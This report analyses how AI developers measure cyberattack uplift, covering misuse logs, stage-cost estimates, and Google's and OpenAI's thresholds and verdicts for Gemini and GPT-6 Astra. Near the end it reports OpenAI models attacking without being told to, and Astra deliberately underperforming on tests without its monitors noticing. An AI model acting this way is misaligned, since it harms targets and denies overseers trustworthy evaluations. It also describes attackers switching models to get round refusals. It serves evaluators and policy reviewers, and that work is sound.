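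An AI company's logs show that an attacker used a model, but rarely whether it helped. Public exploit code illustrates the difference. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI has increased the volume of this code in 2026, but that when VulnCheck rejects a collection of it, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit. Counting uploads would therefore overstate the growth in weaponization.

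Anthropic's risk score combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential harm. It too doesn't compare what the attacker achieved with what they would have achieved without AI, so the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher doesn't measure uplift.

Logs of banned accounts also omit everyone the company didn't catch. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of the year. If the company catches a fifth of each group in the first half, a third of the banned accounts will be higher-risk. If it catches half of the higher-risk group in the second half, and still a fifth of the low-risk group, that share rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase they found, but they also saw more requests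 for help with work inside victims' networks.

A single company's logs may cover only part of an attack. Check Point describes how one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code for the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. An analyst who saw only Anthropic's or only OpenAI's logs would miss one of these uses and could conclude that the attacker needed no AI help with that step. Google's 12,000 cases of Gemini misuse have the same limitation.

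Safeguards also distort the evidence of how attackers use AI. Check Point found that when American models refuse a request, attackers often switch to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen. A stage where a company blocks most requests may therefore look like one where attackers don't want help. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no company has a log of what they do with it.

The logs are also too old to judge a new model by. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers December 2025 to August 2026, and none of its cyberattack cases involved the company's strongest models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may not yet have gained access to them, so the lack of cases doesn't show that the models would be of little use to attackers.

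### Revising the stage costs

When attackers often use AI at a stage, evaluators have good reason to estimate that stage's cost again. To measure how far the cost has fallen, they need incidents that investigators have reconstructed in detail, preferably from the victim's records as well as the AI company's. The experts who estimated the original costs could then judge how long each stage would have taken the same attacker without AI. Their comparison with the actual time should include time spent on failed attempts, checking the AI's output and coordinating the stages. They should give a range wide enough to reflect how few such cases there are.

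It is harder to interpret why attackers rarely use AI for a stage, but testing models on that stage can help. If models do well on realistic tests and attackers still don't use them, then probably either the stage isn't holding attackers back or the safeguards are working. If attackers keep trying to use AI for the stage and failing, the stage is probably an obstacle, and a better model could make a large difference.

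The evaluator should then recalculate the time needed for the whole attack. Excluding SolarWinds' final stage, the average attack in the survey takes about 35 weeks of expert work, including 21 for weaponization and five for reconnaissance. If cases like VoidLink persuade the experts that weaponization now takes a quarter as long, the total falls to about 19 weeks, and reconnaissance rises from 14% of the work to 26%. An evaluator with limited time should then probably test reconnaissance more thoroughly.

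Attackers' real use of AI also changes the starting point for judging the next model. The survey assumed that attackers had no AI, but many now do. If existing models have cut weaponization from 21 weeks to five, a new model that did all of the work would save attackers only the remaining five weeks.

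## Writing the threshold and applying it to a model

A developer that has estimated attackers' costs and tested a model still has to write down when a model becomes too dangerous to release as it is, and then decide whether a particular model has reached that threshold. Google and OpenAI have both done this several times since early 2025. Google first defined its cyber threshold in terms of cost and later in terms of expected harm. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a dangerous model could do.

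### From a tenfold cut in cost to severe harm

In early 2025, a model met Google's threshold for cyber uplift if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude. The threshold turned the cost collapse argument into a rule. That April, Google DeepMind presented its attack-chain tests and linked them to an updated safety framework, which recognised that AI could make attacks cheaper by automating them.

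The September 2025 framework dropped the cost figure. A model now reaches the threshold, called Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google kept this wording in its April 2026 revision.

Expected harm depends on how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 20 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $50 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If one model cuts the cost of the attack by 90% but fear of arrest keeps the criminals to 20 attempts, the expected harm stays the same. If another model cuts the cost by only a third but raises the success rate to 40%, the expected harm rises to $400 million a year, even with the same 20 attempts.

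The new threshold improves on the old one in three respects. It covers the second model instead of the first, provided that an extra $300 million a year counts as severe. It can also account for beginners who had no earlier costs to reduce, and for better evasion, which saves little money but prevents failures.

Google's threshold no longer includes a number. An outsider with cost estimates could at least roughly check a claim of a tenfold cost reduction. "Severe" has no figure attached, and "sufficient" doesn't supply one, because uplift is sufficient when it leads to severe harm. Expected harm also depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as how many criminals will use it and how well their victims defend themselves, so a model could cross the threshold a year after its release without having changed.

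The threshold doesn't specify an attacker either, whereas Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in predefined reference scenarios. The omission is odd because Google DeepMind already has a set of attacks, with cost estimates for each stage, that could serve as reference scenarios for cyber.

The April 2026 framework also added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set such levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for cyber. A model that made moderate attacks on small businesses much more common might therefore not reach any formal level, especially if those attacks don't count as "high impact".

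### Additional to what?

A footnote in the framework defines "additional" harm as harm compared with a world without generative AI. This baseline stops danger from building up unnoticed over several models. If each of four successive models halves the cost of an attack, the attack costs one-sixteenth of what it did before AI with the fourth model, but half of what it did with the third. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large enough change to act on.

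Once a model has reached a threshold, Google decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. At that point, it may take into account what people can already do with other developers' models. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk.

Comparing a model with those already available is sensible for a single release, because withholding it achieves little if attackers can use an equivalent one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A developer should publish both how much easier attacks have become since before AI and how much of that change this release adds.

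### How Google scores a model

Google's main cyber benchmark covers four skills. Google defines reconnaissance as finding information and applying it to an attack, tool development as writing security software, tool usage as using existing tools for routine steps, and operational security as staying hidden during and after an operation. The model can run commands and scripts and search the web, and the software around it prompts it to plan and revise its plans.

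The benchmark has two sets of challenges. The first is the original 50, of which Google now concentrates on the 12 hardest. These test single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The second set has 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks and together cover all seven attack types in the 2025 framework. Google has retired its other cyber tests because they added little beyond these two sets.

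A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. The number of attempts ranges from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty, and can greatly affect the score, as the table shows.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

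The rule is suitably cautious for an early warning, since an attacker who practises in private needs only one success. But two models' scores are comparable only if both models had about the same number of attempts at each challenge. Failure is also more reassuring after more attempts. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, while 200 in a row are compatible with a rate of at most about 1.5%.

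Google says these tests are meant to show the average cost reduction a model would offer people attempting high-impact attacks. The tests still measure cost, but the threshold is now about harm, so experts have to judge how many more attacks would follow from a cost reduction and how much damage they would do. An average can also hide a large cost reduction for one kind of attack.

### The verdicts on Gemini

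Google's Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold, the lower mark that signals a CCL may be close. Google investigated further and concluded that neither had reached the CCL.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, two of them through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. Without them the score would have been 9, compared with 6 for the earlier models. Counting them was the right choice for a warning test, because a real attacker would take the shortcuts too.

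Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12, which again put it above the alert threshold. But it solved none of the 13 whole-attack challenges, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL.

A sceptic could object that Google introduced a harder test just as its model was about to pass the old one, then relied on preliminary results from the new test to clear the model. In Google's defence, it had the new challenges built because it expected the old ones to become too easy, and whole attacks are closer to what the threshold is meant to cover. Both readings fit the published facts. Google could have settled the matter with a dated statement, made before the test, of how many whole attacks would count as reaching the CCL.

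The result of 0 out of 13 also doesn't count partial progress. One purpose of Google's benchmark is to measure partial automation, so the number of stages completed in each whole attack would be worth publishing.

Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (released in 2026) reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas, an online archive of company documents.

The verdict changed with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, when Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Argon's reported score of 12 out of 12 is probably for the original hard challenges, since there are 12 of those and the whole-attack set had 13 a year earlier. If so, the score rose by only one challenge, too little to explain the new verdict. The whole-attack tests, outside testing or the experts' judgment must have influenced it more.

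Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google released Argon first to a select group of trusted defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google's framework allows for this by treating the scale of a release as part of the risk, so the same model may be acceptable for a few hospitals' security teams before it is acceptable for everyone. Releasing a model to defenders first is a better way to give them an advantage than subtracting their expected benefit from the threshold.

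### What "cannot rule out" means

Google applies a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and its models of attackers. If it can't show that a model is below a CCL, Google treats the model as having reached that level and adds safeguards to match.

This is a sensible response to weak tests, but it makes the verdict harder to interpret. A company may be unable to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold because the model has become dangerous, or because the model has solved every challenge and the company has no harder ones. In the second case, better tests could reverse the verdict.

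Such reversals have happened in Google's evaluations for biological and chemical weapons risk. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that CCL, and later confirmed that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro then did significantly better on one set of biology questions, but didn't reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google says the updated framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true, but a reader comparing only the two verdicts would wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable. A developer that changes a threshold should also apply the new version to at least one older model.

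Google found that Gemini 3 Pro still met the cyber alert threshold under the new framework. In Google's September 2025 framework, that threshold was a mark set for particular tests. Since April 2026, it may also be based on expert assessments and other information, which makes it harder to manipulate but also harder for outsiders to check.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber, High and Critical. High is closer to bottleneck analysis because it refers to removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It therefore concerns throughput, and the word "removing" implies that a gain at a stage that isn't holding attackers back doesn't count. The difficulty, as with the Google DeepMind survey, is that someone still has to decide which stages are bottlenecks and for which attackers.

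Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* summarises the High level as the ability to enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies. It also reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI didn't release a model it treated as High until February 2026, so a high score on these challenges evidently wasn't enough on its own for OpenAI to treat a model as High.

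OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold. Like Google, the group made a judgment informed by several tests rather than applying a formula.

The Critical level is more specific. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, and a model that meets either one is Critical:

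- The model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The first condition covers only part of the attack chain, roughly weaponization and exploitation. A model could meet it and still be poor at moving through a network or avoiding detection. OpenAI is in effect assuming that some attackers can already do the rest, a reasonable assumption about intelligence services and the best criminal groups. The second condition covers the whole chain, so it applies even to attackers with no skill.

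Either condition is enough to meet the threshold, but a model has to satisfy every part of that condition. For example, an exploit that needs an expert's help doesn't count towards the first condition, and a model that can break into only one kind of system doesn't meet it.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days' test results and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

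By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the tests contributed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on them, it discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

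Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence mostly concerns the first condition. It is strong because the flaws were new and the exploits worked, so neither memory nor a planted solution can explain the results. It gives weaker support for the word "many", because the announcement's examples cover only a browser and an operating system. Such software runs on a huge number of machines, so the danger is real, but treating two or three examples as representative of many critical systems is still a judgment.

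Outside testers at Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion. They found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could put real systems at risk, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two accounts may differ because the testers used different systems, tools or definitions of "hardened". Both of OpenAI's conditions depend on that word, so the company should say which protections a system needs to count as hardened.

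Irregular's scores on separate tasks also show how much depends on the aggregation rule.

| Skill or rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 77% | 84% |
| Minimum of the three | 51% | 52% |
| OpenAI's verdict | High | Critical |

Judged by the lowest of the three scores, Astra is hardly more dangerous than Sol, and even the average rises by only seven points. OpenAI placed them at different levels because its rule allows a large enough improvement in finding and exploiting flaws to raise a model's level, regardless of evasion. OpenAI didn't base its decision on these percentages, and both models were already near the top of two of the scales. Still, a developer that used the lowest score could have published the same three scores and reported almost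 no change.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. The Critical verdict delayed parts of the work and changed the conditions of the release. At first, only a small group of testers was to have access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model is used with outside tools.

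That monitoring addresses a danger missing from most attack-chain analysis, which is that a model may attack without being told to, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. For models as capable as Astra, OpenAI wants safeguards against severe harm from both this and misuse by criminals. A model could also attack without being told to while in use inside the company, so a threshold that applies only at release would come too late.

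### The rules side by side

Each company uses different rules at different steps, so neither relies only on averaging or only on experts.

| Decision | How the evidence combines |
|---|---|
| Google: is a challenge solved? | One success is enough, however many attempts fail |
| Google: has the model reached the alert threshold? | Chiefly a count of hard challenges solved, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another |
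| Google: has it reached the CCL? | Experts weigh the whole-attack results with the other evidence |
| OpenAI: is the model High? | A committee reviews results from several tests |
| OpenAI: is it Critical? | Either of two conditions is enough, but every part of that condition must hold |

Google's order of steps is sensible because a lenient count gives an early warning, and a stricter test of whole attacks then guards against a false alarm. But the count treats all 12 challenges as equal. A model that solves only six might still make the largest difference to a particular attacker if those six cover the stage where that attacker gets stuck.

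OpenAI's Critical conditions are easier to test directly, because the software's maker can confirm that a zero-day exploit works, but they are less informative about harm. A model that found such exploits only after millions of dollars of computing would meet the first condition, while one that let thousands of beginners carry out familiar attacks might meet neither. Google's wording covers the second kind of model better, at least where the attacks are high-impact.

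Neither company reaches its final verdict by adding up savings across the stages. Google comes closest because it estimates the average reduction in cost, but it leaves the verdict to experts and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Expert judgment is easier to trust when outsiders can see what the experts had to decide. A regulator or independent tester reviewing those judgments should first ask which attackers the developer had in mind. The Frontier Model Forum recommends detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. For each scenario, the reviewer should also ask for the cost of every stage without AI, the chance of completing it, and the range of the experts' estimates. Google has already asked specialists for much of this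 information.

With those figures, a developer can write a threshold that others can check. Suppose the attacker is an experienced ransomware gang and the target is a hospital with staff who watch for intruders. Without AI, each attempt takes 60 days of work and one in ten succeeds, so the gang needs 600 days of work per success. The developer decides in advance that a model crosses the threshold if it reduces that figure to below 150 days. Tests then suggest that with the model, an attempt takes 40 days and one in four succeeds. That is 160 days per success, so the model falls just short of the threshold.

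The model in this example is close to the threshold. It would cross it with a success rate of 27% instead of 25%, and few tests are precise enough to tell those two rates apart. The developer should therefore conclude that it can't rule out the threshold for this model. Reporting only "not reached" would hide this uncertainty from the reviewer.

The reviewer should see a copy of the rule dated before the tests began, including the number of attempts, how shortcuts are treated and the result that would change the verdict. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would show whether one whole attack out of 13 would have been enough to change the verdict, or whether it would have taken seven. A developer may have good reasons to depart from its rule after seeing the results, but it should then publish both the original verdict and its reasons for changing it.

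Reviewers also need evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do so on tests when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a section on deliberate underperformance under biological and chemical risks, but no separate one under cyber. A model's failure on a challenge is reassuring only if the developer has checked for deliberate underperformance, for instance by looking for tasks the model fails even though it succeeds at harder ones of the same kind.

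Finally, a developer should estimate stage costs again at least every six months, and sooner if a model reaches an alert threshold or investigators find attackers using AI at a stage where the developer had assumed they couldn't. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and more often if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. But only 11 months passed between the finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL and the finding that Argon might not be, and OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months.
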